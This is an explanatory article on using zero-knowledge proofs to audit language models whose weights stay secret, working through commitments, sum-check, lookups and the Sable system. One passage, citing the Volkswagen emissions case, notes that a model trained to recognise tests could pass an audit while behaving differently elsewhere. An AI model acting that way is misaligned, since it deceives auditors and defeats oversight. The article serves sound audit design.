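# Zero-knowledge proofs for checking AI systems while keeping the checks secret

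## What does a zero-knowledge proof show, and what does it hide from whom?

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party convinces another that a claim is true while keeping the evidence for it secret. The idea comes from cryptography. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set out the definitions in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), having first circulated them in 1985. They had in mind protocols between parties who distrust each other, where one side must convince the other of a fact without revealing anything more. Their opening example concerns a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Someone can prove that a graph has a tour through every point by showing one, but whoever reads that proof then learns the tour itself as well as the fact that one exists.

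Checks on AI systems run into the same difficulty. A company that has trained a model often keeps its weights secret. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) attributes this secrecy to the enormous costs of training and the weights' value as intellectual property. Regulators and customers may still need to know whether the model has some property. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes this conflict under the EU's AI Act, which requires evidence of compliance from companies that cannot easily open their models and data to inspection.

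### An owner, an auditor and a claim

Suppose an owner holds the secret weights of a language model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The auditor has a criterion, which is a program that tests a model for a property and returns pass or fail. This one runs the model on 100 dangerous requests, counts the refusals by a fixed rule, and returns "pass" if there are at least 95. The party that produces a proof is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Here the owner must be the prover, because only the owner has the weights, and the auditor is the verifier. In another arrangement, the auditor could be the prover, for example to show the public that it applied the criterion it promised.

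The two must first fix the statement, the exact claim that the prover will prove. ZKProof (2018), in a reference document on the field's terms, builds a statement from an instance and a relation. The relation is a set of permissible pairs of an instance and a witness, and the statement claims that the given instance has a witness. The witness is the secret data that makes the claim true. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the same thing as an equation, C(x, w) = y, where C is a computation, x its public input, y its public output and w the witness. In the audit, C runs the criterion, x contains the 100 requests, y is "pass" and w contains the weights. In the documentation of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that relies on such proofs, the witness also includes every intermediate value that the prover supplies. For a neural network, these would include the activations, the numbers that each layer passes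 to the next.

The statement is too weak as it stands, because the owner could prove that *some* weights pass the criterion by building a toy model that refuses everything. The statement has to identify specific weights without showing them. Cryptographers do this with a commitment, a short value that fixes secret data in advance without revealing it. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, compares it to putting an object in a locked box. The receiver cannot see what is inside (the commitment is hiding), and the sender cannot later swap the object for another (the commitment is binding).

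A simple way to make a commitment is to use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The owner appends random digits to the data, hashes the whole and publishes the hash. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, fixes the weights with a Merkle root. The software hashes the weights piece by piece, then hashes the hashes together until only one short value, the root, remains. The root is a public input to every proof. The auditor's statement becomes "the owner has weights that match this commitment, and the criterion returns 'pass' on them".

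The owner must commit to the model before seeing the auditor's 100 requests. Otherwise, the owner could train a special model for those requests and commit to that one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a protocol for proving the result of an evaluation that an auditor has chosen, requires this order.

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If the published value is compatible with two different secrets, a sender with unlimited computing power can find both and claim to have committed to either. If it is compatible with only one, a receiver with unlimited computing power can search until it finds the secret. One of the two guarantees therefore depends on the assumption that some computation is too hard to carry out in practice.

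The auditor should therefore ask for proof that the owner *has* weights matching the commitment, not just that such weights *exist*. A typical hash has 256 bits and the weights of a large model have billions, so a vast number of different sets of weights must share each hash. The auditor would learn almost nothing from a proof that a matching set exists. A proof that the owner has one is informative because finding a second matching set is infeasible. Cryptographers define "has" using an extractor, a procedure that could compute the witness if given control of the prover's program. A protocol with an extractor is a proof of knowledge. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial language-model services, includes an extraction guarantee for the weights and fixes them at publication, before any proof's challenges.

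### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

In a classical proof, the prover writes down the witness and the verifier checks it. Vadhan names two additions that make it possible to prove a statement without revealing anything beyond its truth. The verifier may make random choices and tolerate a small probability of error, and the two parties exchange messages instead of relying on a written proof. Such an exchange must have two properties to count as an interactive proof.

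Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with small probability, whatever the prover does. Vadhan sets these thresholds at no less than 2/3 and no more than 1/3, but the exact values hardly matter because the parties can repeat the protocol many times and use the majority result, which brings the probabilities exponentially fast toward 1 and 0. Cryptographers distinguish proofs, which are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from arguments, which are sound only against provers with realistic computing power. The AI literature commonly calls both "proofs".

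Soundness depends only on how the verifier behaves. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover's program, or even know what it is, as long as the verifier trusts its own coin tosses. Zero knowledge depends only on how the prover behaves, so each party can protect itself by following its own half of the protocol.

Zero knowledge is harder to define, because the definition has to make "the verifier learns nothing else" precise. Goldwasser and colleagues define it using a simulator, an efficient program that receives the statement, but neither the witness nor any help from the prover, and produces fake transcripts of the conversation. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient strategy a verifier might follow, some simulator produces transcripts that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Anything the verifier could work out from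 a real transcript, it could also work out from a fake one it made alone, so the verifier learns nothing from the real transcript except that the statement is true.

The definition has to cover "every efficient strategy" because a protocol can reveal nothing to an honest verifier and still leak information to a dishonest one, as an example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows. A number is a quadratic residue modulo x if it is the remainder when some square is divided by x (leaving aside numbers that share a factor with x). For large x whose factors are secret, nobody knows how to recognise residues efficiently. Suppose a prover who can recognise them wants to show that y is not a residue. The verifier sends a list of numbers, some of them random squares and some of them random squares multiplied by y, and the prover sorts them into the two kinds. If y were a residue, the two kinds would look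 alike and the prover could only guess. An honest verifier learns nothing from the sorting, because it made the numbers and already knew the answer. A dishonest verifier can add the number 42 to the list and find out whether 42 is a residue, which it could not have computed itself. The protocol is therefore sound, but nobody can show that it is zero-knowledge, and Goldwasser and colleagues had to design a more careful one.

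They also allowed the verifier to start with extra information, such as the record of earlier conversations. This let them prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when it is repeated many times, which matters to an owner who expects more than one audit.

### Three colours and ten edges

The best-known zero-knowledge protocol is about colouring graphs. It comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, a paper of 1991. A graph is three-colourable if someone can give each vertex one of three colours so that every edge joins two different colours. Both parties know the graph. The prover knows a colouring and wants to convince the verifier that one exists. In the physical version of the protocol, one round goes like this:

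1. The prover shuffles the names of the colours at random, so that all the red vertices might become blue, all the blue ones green and all the green ones red. It then locks each vertex's colour in a box with that vertex's number on it and hands over all the boxes without the keys.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
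4. The verifier opens them, and rejects if the two colours are the same.

Then the prover shuffles the colours again, locks them in new boxes, and the next round begins. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds for a graph with m edges, so a graph with 10 edges takes 100 rounds.

If the graph is three-colourable, the honest prover passes every round. Some graphs are not, for example one with 10 edges, six of which connect four vertices to one another, because those four vertices would need four different colours. However the prover fills the boxes for this graph, at least one edge will have two equal colours or something that is not a colour. The boxes are locked before the verifier chooses an edge, so the prover cannot move the fault. The verifier therefore finds a bad edge with probability at least 1/10, and the prover survives the round with probability at most 0.9. The verifier makes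 a fresh choice each time, so earlier rounds don't help the prover, and the probability of surviving all 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.003%, or one chance in 38,000. If the auditor wants a lower probability, another 100 rounds bring it below one in a billion.

In each round, the verifier sees two different colours, picked at random. The prover must shuffle the colours again before each round. If it kept the same colour names throughout, a verifier with 100 questions about 10 edges would almost certainly ask about every edge and could write down the entire colouring.

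The simulator for this protocol illustrates the general argument. It has no valid colouring. It guesses which edge the verifier will choose, puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge, and fills the other boxes with junk. Then it runs the verifier's program. If the program chooses the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and adds the round to its transcript. Otherwise it discards the round, rewinds the program to the start of that round, and tries again. With 10 edges, each round takes about 10 attempts, so a complete fake transcript takes roughly 1,000 attempts.

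The simulator can produce a flawless transcript without a colouring because it can take a round back. A prover facing a live verifier has to lock the boxes before hearing the question, so one who cheats almost always fails. The verifier's confidence comes entirely from that order. The transcript is therefore weak evidence for anyone who was not there, since they cannot rule out that the two parties made it up. For proofs that anyone can check later, designers commonly use the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of the prover's own messages.

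The simulator also depends on the rounds coming one after another. If the prover sent the boxes for all 100 rounds at once, the simulator would have to guess 100 edges together, with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Goldreich and colleagues discuss the same obstacle for a related protocol and report later work that makes it unlikely that the all-at-once version of that protocol is zero-knowledge.

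In the digital version, commitments replace the boxes. The prover encrypts each colour together with a fresh random string and sends the results. To open a box, it reveals the colour and the string, and the verifier repeats the encryption to check that it matches. Each encrypted message can have only one decryption, so the prover cannot change a colour after sending it. However, the secrecy now depends on the encryption. The simulator's boxes contain junk instead of the prover's colours, and the two transcripts look alike only because no efficient program can break the encryption.

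Current systems for language models still face the problem that the fresh shuffle solves. *Sable* (2026) proves that a language model's output is correct down to the last bit, but its main proof is not zero-knowledge, and each proof gives the verifier some values calculated from the record of the computation. This is harmless for models with public weights, which *Sable* is meant for. If the weights were secret, *Sable* estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak them. *FlashProve-Next* covers every value that depends on the weights with new random numbers in each proof, so its secrecy bound does not limit how many proofs the owner may issue. A proof can be short and quick to check and still give away parts of the witness, so an owner who reads that a system produces "proofs" of a model's computation should ask separately whether they are zero-knowledge.

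### Why one puzzle covers almost every audit

The colouring game is useful beyond graphs because three-colourability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a witness that a computer can check efficiently, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. A standard procedure can therefore turn any statement with an efficiently checkable witness into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the statement is true. Goldreich and colleagues use this to obtain zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP. The prover and verifier each translate the statement into the same graph, then play the colouring game on it.

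A real-world prover also needs a colouring of that graph, and finding one from scratch could take impractically long. But the standard translation also converts witnesses, so an owner who has the weights can efficiently turn them into a colouring. The whole result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Vadhan calls this the most basic assumption of cryptography that relies on hard computations.

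The audit meets this condition because a computer that is given the weights can check that they match the commitment, run the model on the 100 requests, count the refusals and compare the number with 95, all in about the time it takes to use the model 100 times. So a zero-knowledge proof of the statement exists in principle, as it does for any criterion that a program can evaluate in reasonable time. Proving it by colouring would be impractical, because a graph with a million edges would need a trillion rounds and the graph for a neural network would be far larger. Systems that handle neural networks instead express the computation as additions and multiplications, which they check with much shorter proofs.

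A witness must be efficiently checkable, which excludes some claims an auditor might want proved. "The model refuses at least 95 of these 100 requests" meets this condition, but "No request of any length will make the model give dangerous help" does not obviously meet it, because the only way to check that claim from the weights alone is to try every request, and there are far too many. To prove the second claim, an owner would need a further certificate, such as a mathematical argument about the weights, and nobody knows how to produce one for large language models.

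The definitions guarantee that a prover can convince a verifier of a true statement but not of a false one. They do not give the prover a way to show that a statement is false. If an owner has promised a proof of "pass" and the model fails the criterion, the owner can stay silent, and the auditor cannot tell whether the model failed or a computer broke down. Including the result in the statement fixes this. The owner then proves "on these weights the criterion returns y" for whichever y is correct, and owes the auditor a proof whether the model passes or fails.

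### The statement is not secret

In every definition of a zero-knowledge proof since 1985, the statement is the *common input*, the text that both sides have before the first message, and only the witness is secret. Short descriptions often get this wrong. Scaramuzza and colleagues, for example, write in their abstract that a zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true "without revealing any information about the statement itself". Their introduction correctly describes the proof as revealing nothing beyond the statement's validity.

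An ordinary zero-knowledge proof hides the model but not the test. In the colouring game, the verifier has to know the graph to pick an edge. A public translation turns the statement into the graph, so a different criterion gives a different graph. In the audit, the owner and the auditor both know that the criterion consists of 100 particular requests and a threshold of 95. If the owner publishes the proof, anyone who checks it needs the criterion too.

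For many audits that is appropriate, because the standard should be public. It becomes a problem when knowing the test makes it easier to beat. An owner who knows the 100 requests can train the model to refuse exactly those, and publishing a list of dangerous requests may itself do harm.

One way to hide the criterion is to move it from the statement into the witness. The statement must then tie the criterion to something outside the prover's control, such as a commitment that the auditor published earlier. Otherwise the statement is only "these weights pass some criterion", which is true of any model because the criterion could be a program that always returns "pass". Even with the commitment, the prover needs the whole witness to make the proof, and so must know both the weights and the criterion. This doesn't prevent keeping the criterion from the public, but it is a serious obstacle to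 keeping it from the model's owner.

Four different wishes hide behind the phrase "a secret check", and they call for different tools.

| What stays secret | From whom | Is an ordinary zero-knowledge proof enough? | What the job takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The auditor | Yes | The weights go into the witness, and the statement contains a commitment to them |
| The criterion | The public | No, because the criterion is part of the statement | The criterion goes into the witness too, tied to a commitment |
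| The criterion | The owner | No, because the prover must know the whole witness | A joint computation in which neither side shows its input, or isolated hardware that both sides trust |
| The criterion | The model | No, because the model is not a party to the proof | Control over what the model meets in training and what it can recognise in the test |

The joint computation in the third row is an example of secure two-party computation, in which two parties compute a result from their private inputs and neither learns anything except the result. Vadhan recounts how Yao, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed in the 1980s that a protocol for this exists for every function a computer can evaluate efficiently. Each party uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that it is following the protocol without revealing its input.

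The fourth row differs in kind from the others and is easy to misread, because people speak loosely of a model "proving" something about itself. The prover is actually whoever runs the proof software, normally the owner. That software treats the model as data, with the weights and activations as numbers in the witness, as in *FlashProve-Next*. Zero knowledge limits what a verifier can learn from a transcript, but not what reaches the model, which has to process the 100 requests for there to be anything to prove.

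Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the cars' makers had programmed their software to behave differently under audit conditions. A zero-knowledge proof would have correctly shown that the committed software produced clean results on the test bench, so it would not have exposed the cheating. A language model whose training has made it sensitive to the signs of a test could pass the auditor's criterion in the same way, and the proof that it passed would still be sound.

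## How is a neural network's computation turned into a proof?

A language model is a stack of similar layers that run one after another (64 of them in Qwen2.5-32B). Each layer takes a row of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), multiplies the rows by matrices of weights, rounds the results, and applies a few functions that are not sums or products, such as the exponential. To prove that the layers were computed correctly, the owner replaces the decimals with whole numbers, writes every operation as an equation, commits to the weights and the intermediate values, proves that the equations hold, and finally removes the need for a live verifier. *Sable* specifies the whole procedure for Qwen2.5-32B, including every rounding step.

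### Whole numbers instead of decimals

Computers normally run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits. Because of the rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the software and on how many requests the server handles at once. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and therefore the tokens that follow. A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result, so the owner builds an integer model, a version of the network that uses only whole-number arithmetic.

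Suppose one output of a layer depends on two inputs, 1.9 and 0.7, with weights 0.30 and −0.45. The exact answer is 0.30 × 1.9 − 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.255. *Sable* stores inputs and weights as whole numbers from −127 to 127, each with a power of two as its scale. With a scale of 64, the inputs become 122 and 45 after rounding. With a scale of 256, the weights become 77 and −115. The integer model then computes

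77 × 122 − 115 × 45 = 4,219,

which represents 4,219 / (64 × 256), or about 0.2575. All the inputs in a row share one scale, and all the weights that feed one output share another, so the sum is exact and the software can apply the scales once, at the end. If the next step needs its numbers in units of 1/1,024, the software divides 4,219 by 16 and rounds to 264.

The software scales each row of activations by a fixed rule, using the finest scale at which every number in the row still fits. *Sable* defines each operation to have exactly one valid result, because an owner who could choose how to round could steer the model's output while satisfying every equation.

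*FlashProve-Next* objects to this approach because commercial services run the floating-point model, whose output diverges from the integer model's on long texts and whenever two tokens are nearly tied. If the owner proves facts about the integer model but serves the floating-point one, the auditor has tested a model similar to the one people use, but not the same. The owner can avoid this by serving the integer model itself, though this loses some accuracy, and *Sable* includes an engine for that purpose.

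### Equations in a finite field

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. To add or multiply in this field, we do the usual arithmetic and take the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13 and 10 × 10 = 3. The number 96 acts as −1, because adding 1 to it gives 0. Every number except 0 has a reciprocal. For instance, 1/7 is 14, because 7 × 14 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433, which is just under 2³¹, so each number fits in a 32-bit word and the arithmetic is fast.

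*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the claim about a whole network as a single equation, f_θ(x) − y = 0, where x and y are again the public input and output, and θ stands for the secret weights. To prove this equation, the owner breaks it into a very large number of small ones.

The sum in the example is already a field equation. Rounding is not a sum or a product, but the verifier can check it with one. The prover supplies the rounded result and the remainder:

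4,219 + 8 = 16 × 264 + 3.

Adding 8, half of 16, turns rounding down into rounding to the nearest whole number. The equation alone doesn't prove that the rounding is correct, since 265 would also satisfy it with a remainder of −13, and 263 with a remainder of 19. The prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. This is awkward in a field, where "less than" has no natural meaning (modulo 97, 96 is the largest number but also equals −1), so the proof uses a lookup table to check the range.

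### Fixing the numbers in advance

Before the verifier asks anything, the owner commits to the weights. A plain hash would fix them, but the owner must also later prove the result of a calculation on the committed numbers without opening them all. *Sable* therefore treats each column of N weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at 2N points (a Reed–Solomon code), and builds a Merkle tree over those values. Two different polynomials with N coefficients agree at fewer than N points, so changing even one weight changes more than half of the 2N values. A verifier who opens a modest number of random positions, 153 in *Sable*, will almost certainly notice a mismatch.

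The owner encodes and commits to the weights once, and every later proof refers to the same short commitment, so an auditor knows that all the proofs concern the same model.

The activations differ for every input. The owner runs the integer model, records the intermediate values, and commits to them before receiving any random numbers, just as the prover in the colouring game locks its boxes before hearing which edge the verifier has chosen. The owner can leave out values that follow from others by addition and multiplication. In the example, the owner commits to 264 but not to 4,219, because that sum can be derived from the inputs and weights.

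The networks in *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early system for proving that a network was trained as claimed, use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No addition or multiplication links ReLU's input to its output, so the chain of equations breaks at every ReLU. The prover has to commit to the numbers before and after each ReLU, then reconnect them by supplying the absolute value and sign of each input.

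### The sum-check protocol

The verifier can't check the equations by redoing the computation because it doesn't have the weights, and checking a proof should take less work than the computation itself. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990, lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of 0 and 1 for its variables while evaluating the polynomial at only one point.

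Take g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 1, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. The prover claims this total, and the two parties check it one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1), leaving the first variable open, and sends the result, 7X + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 9, and checks that they add up to 11.
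2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 5, and puts it in for X, which gives 7 × 5 + 2 = 37. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends g(5, X), which is 15X + 11. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 11 and 26, and checks that they add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks a second challenge, say 7, and gets 15 × 7 + 11 = 116, which is 19 modulo 97. It then computes g(5, 7) directly, gets 19 as well, and accepts.

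Suppose the prover claims that the total is 12. It can't send the true line, 7X + 2, because the verifier's first check would fail, so it sends 8X + 2, which passes because 2 + 10 = 12. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet only at X = 0. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 42 and the true one 37, so the prover now has to defend another false total. It might send 20X + 11, which passes the next check because 11 + 31 = 42. At the challenge 7, this line gives 54 but the verifier's own calculation gives 19, so the verifier rejects the claim.

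The prover's false claim is accepted only if a random challenge is a point where a false line crosses the true one. The probability of this is at most 1/97 in each round, so at most 2/97 overall, or about 2%. For a polynomial with n variables and degree at most d in each, the bound is nd divided by the size of the field.

A 2% chance that cheating succeeds is far too high, but a larger field makes it negligible. *Sable* keeps the network's numbers modulo p and draws the sum-check challenges from an extension of that field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. For a sum over a billion terms, which takes 30 variables, and a degree of 3, the chance is at most 90/2¹²⁴, less than one in 10³⁵. With challenges modulo p, the bound would be about one in 24 million, which is too weak against a prover who can make many attempts in private.

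### A matrix product at one random point

To apply sum-check to a network, the prover has to turn tables of numbers into polynomials. The polynomial g above is an example. It is the only polynomial that takes the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 at the four combinations of 0 and 1 and has no squares or higher powers of a variable. Every table with 2ⁿ entries has exactly one such polynomial in n variables, called its multilinear extension. For a table f, the value at a point r is

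f̃(r) = Σₓ eq(r, x) · f(x),

where x runs over all strings of n zeros and ones, and eq(r, x) is the product of the factors rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ). If r is itself a string of zeros and ones, eq is 1 at x = r and 0 everywhere else, so the formula returns the table entry. At any other point it mixes all the entries together. Two tables that differ in even one entry therefore have different extensions, which agree at a random point with probability at most n divided by the size of the field. A verifier can compare two enormous tables by comparing one number from each.

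Matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's arithmetic. If C = AB, then for any row point r and column point s,

C̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) · B̃(k, s),

where k runs over the columns of A, written in binary. The verifier picks r and s at random, the prover states the value on the left, and a single sum-check over k proves that the right side matches it.

In a small example modulo 97, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = 5 and s = 7, the values of Ã are 11 and 12 and the values of B̃ are 12 and 14, so the right side is 11 × 12 + 12 × 14 = 300, which is 9 modulo 97. The extension of the correct product also equals 9 at that point. If the prover changed the last entry of the product from 50 to 51, the extension would equal 44 instead.

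Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 69 billion multiplications. The prover's work for the sum-check grows with the number of matrix entries, about 34 million here, and the verifier takes part in 12 rounds. Proving a matrix multiplication therefore takes much less computation than doing it, and other parts of the proof account for most of the computation.

When the sum-check ends, the verifier needs one value of Ã and one of B̃. If B holds weights, the value of B̃ comes from the commitment. The prover uses random numbers to fold the encoded column in half repeatedly until one number remains, which is the value of the extension. The verifier checks the folding at the randomly chosen positions. If A holds activations, the value of Ã becomes a new claim about the output of the preceding step. The proof therefore runs backwards from the model's answer, through every layer,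 to the input, which the verifier already knows. Peng and colleagues say that many systems for neural networks build on sum-check because it fits layered computations in this way.

Sun and colleagues found that the order of the layers matters less once the prover has committed to the values around each activation function. Products from different layers can then be stacked, and one extra set of challenges compresses them into a single product. For N products, the proof grows by an amount proportional to log N instead of growing N-fold.

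Each rounding equation must hold separately, so the prover can't just show that the errors add up to zero. An error of +1 in one place would cancel an error of −1 in another. The verifier instead picks a random point τ and multiplies the error in row x by eq(τ, x) before adding. If any error is nonzero, the weighted total is zero only with negligible probability. This turns millions of separate equations into one sum, which sum-check can verify.

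### Lookup tables for everything else

Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, uses exponentials and division. Activation functions bend or cut off their input. Over a finite field, representing these functions would take polynomials of very high degree, and a sum-check needs more computation as the degree rises. Some early systems replaced the activation function with squaring or a polynomial approximation, but Sun and colleagues note that the result is no longer a standard network.

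The alternative is to list every permitted input with its output in a public table, and to prove that the table contains each pair the network used. *Sable* has one table with 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million, for all its functions, and a tag in each row identifies the function. It also uses this table to check the range condition from the rounding example, by looking up 3 among the rows tagged for 4-bit numbers to show that it lies between 0 and 15.

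In the model's attention step, softmax is applied to each token's scores for itself and every earlier token. The integer model finds the highest score M, subtracts each score from M, looks up each difference in a table of exponentials, adds up the results, and uses a table of reciprocals for the division. If a dishonest prover gives a value for M that is lower than one of the scores, the difference for that score is negative. In the field, that is a number close to p, far beyond the end of the exponential table at 2²³, so the lookup fails. If the prover gives a value higher than all the scores, it fails another check, which requires it to identify the position M came from and prove that the score there equals M.

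A lookup argument proves that all these pairs are in the table without checking them one by one. *Sable* uses a method called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Suppose the network looked up a₁, …, a_N, and let m(v) be the number of times it used the table entry v. The prover commits to the counts m(v) and shows that

1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v)

at a random Z that the verifier picks afterwards. If the table is {0, 1, 2, 3} and the lookups are 1, 3 and 3, the counts are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and the two sides are the same expression. At Z = 10, both equal 82 modulo 97. If one of the lookups were 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts could produce that term on the right. The two sides would then agree only at a few unlucky values of Z.

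Each lookup involves a tag, an input and an output, so the verifier also supplies random multipliers to combine them into one number. Two different rows almost never combine to the same number, so a prover can't pair a genuine input with the wrong output. To avoid divisions, the prover repeatedly adds the fractions in pairs until one remains, using a sum-check at each level.

LogUp can fail in small fields. If a prover used the same forbidden value p times, its terms would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the equation would not detect the forgery. Realistic proofs are large enough for this to happen. A *Sable* proof for a text of 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and gives each chunk its own counts.

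### Equations that hold only modulo p

An equation between whole numbers also holds modulo p, but an equation that holds modulo p can be false for whole numbers. For example, 10 × 10 = 3 modulo 97. A prover could exploit this to change a network's computation and still satisfy every equation in the proof.

In the rounding example, 8 is added to 4,219 before dividing by 16, so the honest result is 264 with a remainder of 3. With *Sable*'s prime, p, a dishonest prover could instead claim 133,169,416 with a remainder of 4. That remainder is in the permitted range, and 16 × 133,169,416 + 4 is p + 4,227, which equals 4,219 + 8 modulo p. To prevent this, *Sable* adds a lookup that keeps the rounded result between −2²³ and 2²³ (about ±8.4 million), which excludes the forged result.

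*Sable* describes a subtler case in the step that rescales a row of activations by its overall size. This step adds 1 to the sum of the row's squares, then multiplies or divides the result by a power of 4 to bring it between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. If the result is 130,050, the prover should divide it by 4. But 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 modulo p and so also lies in the target range. A prover could therefore multiply by 2¹⁴ instead, making the row's size come out about 255 times too small. *Sable* blocks this by allowing multiplication only when the number being scaled is below 2¹⁶. A test confirmed that this bound is necessary, since the verifier rejected the forged row but accepted it once the developers removed the bound.

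If the two sides of an equation differ by less than p, the equation holds modulo p exactly when it holds for whole numbers, because the only multiple of p strictly between −p and p is zero. *Sable* bounds every equation in this way. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, which is safe, but the sums in the attention step grow with the length of the text. To stay within the bounds, the integer model computes these sums in blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block before combining them. Two earlier systems for language models, zkLLM and zkGPT, use much larger primes so that one field element can hold any intermediate value, but this makes the arithmetic slower.

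The bounds assume that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for a public model by recomputing the commitment. When the weights are secret, the auditor can't do this and doesn't trust the owner, who computed the commitment, so the owner would have to prove the range once for each model. *Sable* estimates that this proof would take 33 billion lookups, a small fraction of the number in one long proof, but doesn't implement it.

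The integer model is also undefined on any input that pushes a value out of bounds, and an honest owner can't produce a proof for such an input. *Sable* found no such inputs in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause problems. But an owner who knows the weights could search for one and use it as an excuse to refuse a proof. The auditor can check that excuse by running the input, but only if the model is public.

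### Replacing the verifier with a hash

In the protocol described so far, a live verifier has to send every challenge. With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the prover instead hashes everything it has sent up to that point and uses the result as the challenge. A verifier later recomputes the hashes from the finished proof and checks that the prover used the right challenges.

This works only if the prover must fix each message before learning the challenge that tests it. In the sum-check example, a prover who knew that the first challenge would be 5 could claim a total of 12 and send 50X + 78. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it passes the verifier's check, and its value at 5 is the true one, 37. The prover could then answer honestly, and the verifier would accept the false total. The hash prevents this because any change to the message changes the challenge unpredictably.

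The order of hashing therefore matters as much as the order of locking boxes and choosing edges. In *Sable*, the prover first hashes the statement, including the commitment to the weights, the input and the output. It then adds the commitments to the activations and the lookup counts before deriving the random Z for the lookups. It derives the challenges of each sum-check after the corresponding messages, and finally the positions at which the verifier will open the committed columns. If a system left the statement out of the hash, the prover could choose it after seeing the challenges.

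Removing the verifier also gives the prover unlimited private attempts. In a field of 97 elements, a dishonest prover could keep changing its messages and recomputing the hash, and would succeed after about 50 tries. *Sable* puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at no more than about 2⁻¹⁰³, so a prover who computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would have at most about a one in 10¹³ chance of succeeding. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that the prover must solve, using about a billion hashes, before it learns which positions it has to open.

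The security argument assumes the hash is a truly random function, which no real hash is. Cryptographers have built artificial protocols that lose their soundness when a hash replaces the live verifier, but the assumption is standard in deployed systems.

### What zero knowledge adds

The protocol described so far is sound, but it is not zero-knowledge, because the sum-check messages depend on the secret data. Suppose the four values 1, 1, 3 and 6 were secret weights. From the messages 7X + 2 and 15X + 11, the verifier gets three independent equations in four unknowns. This cuts the number of possible tables from 97⁴, about 89 million, to 97. A second proof with a different first challenge would reveal the whole table.

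To fix this, the prover masks g with a random polynomial h of the same shape. It commits to h and states its sum. The verifier then picks a random nonzero multiplier ρ, and they run the sum-check on g + ρh. Suppose h = 40 + 13x₁ + 71x₂ + 5x₁x₂, whose sum is 42 modulo 97, and ρ = 2. The new total is 11 + 2 × 42 = 95, and the first message is 69X + 13 instead of 7X + 2. It passes the check because 13 + 82 = 95, but since h is random, any other message with the same total was equally likely. The prover must fix h and its sum before learning ρ, because otherwise it could misstate the sum of h by just enough to cover a lie about g.

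Masks protect the messages, but the commitments can leak too. Each *Sable* proof opens some of the encoded weight values, and half of the encoded values are enough to reconstruct a column, so secret weights would leak after enough proofs. A hiding commitment mixes random numbers into every column before encoding it and adds random digits to each piece before hashing, so the opened positions reveal nothing about the weights. According to *Sable*, a zero-knowledge version would need these two changes, masks for the sum-checks (including those in the lookup argument), and coarser reporting of the lookup totals. Each is a standard technique, but *Sable* says that combining them with its prover needs its own security analysis.

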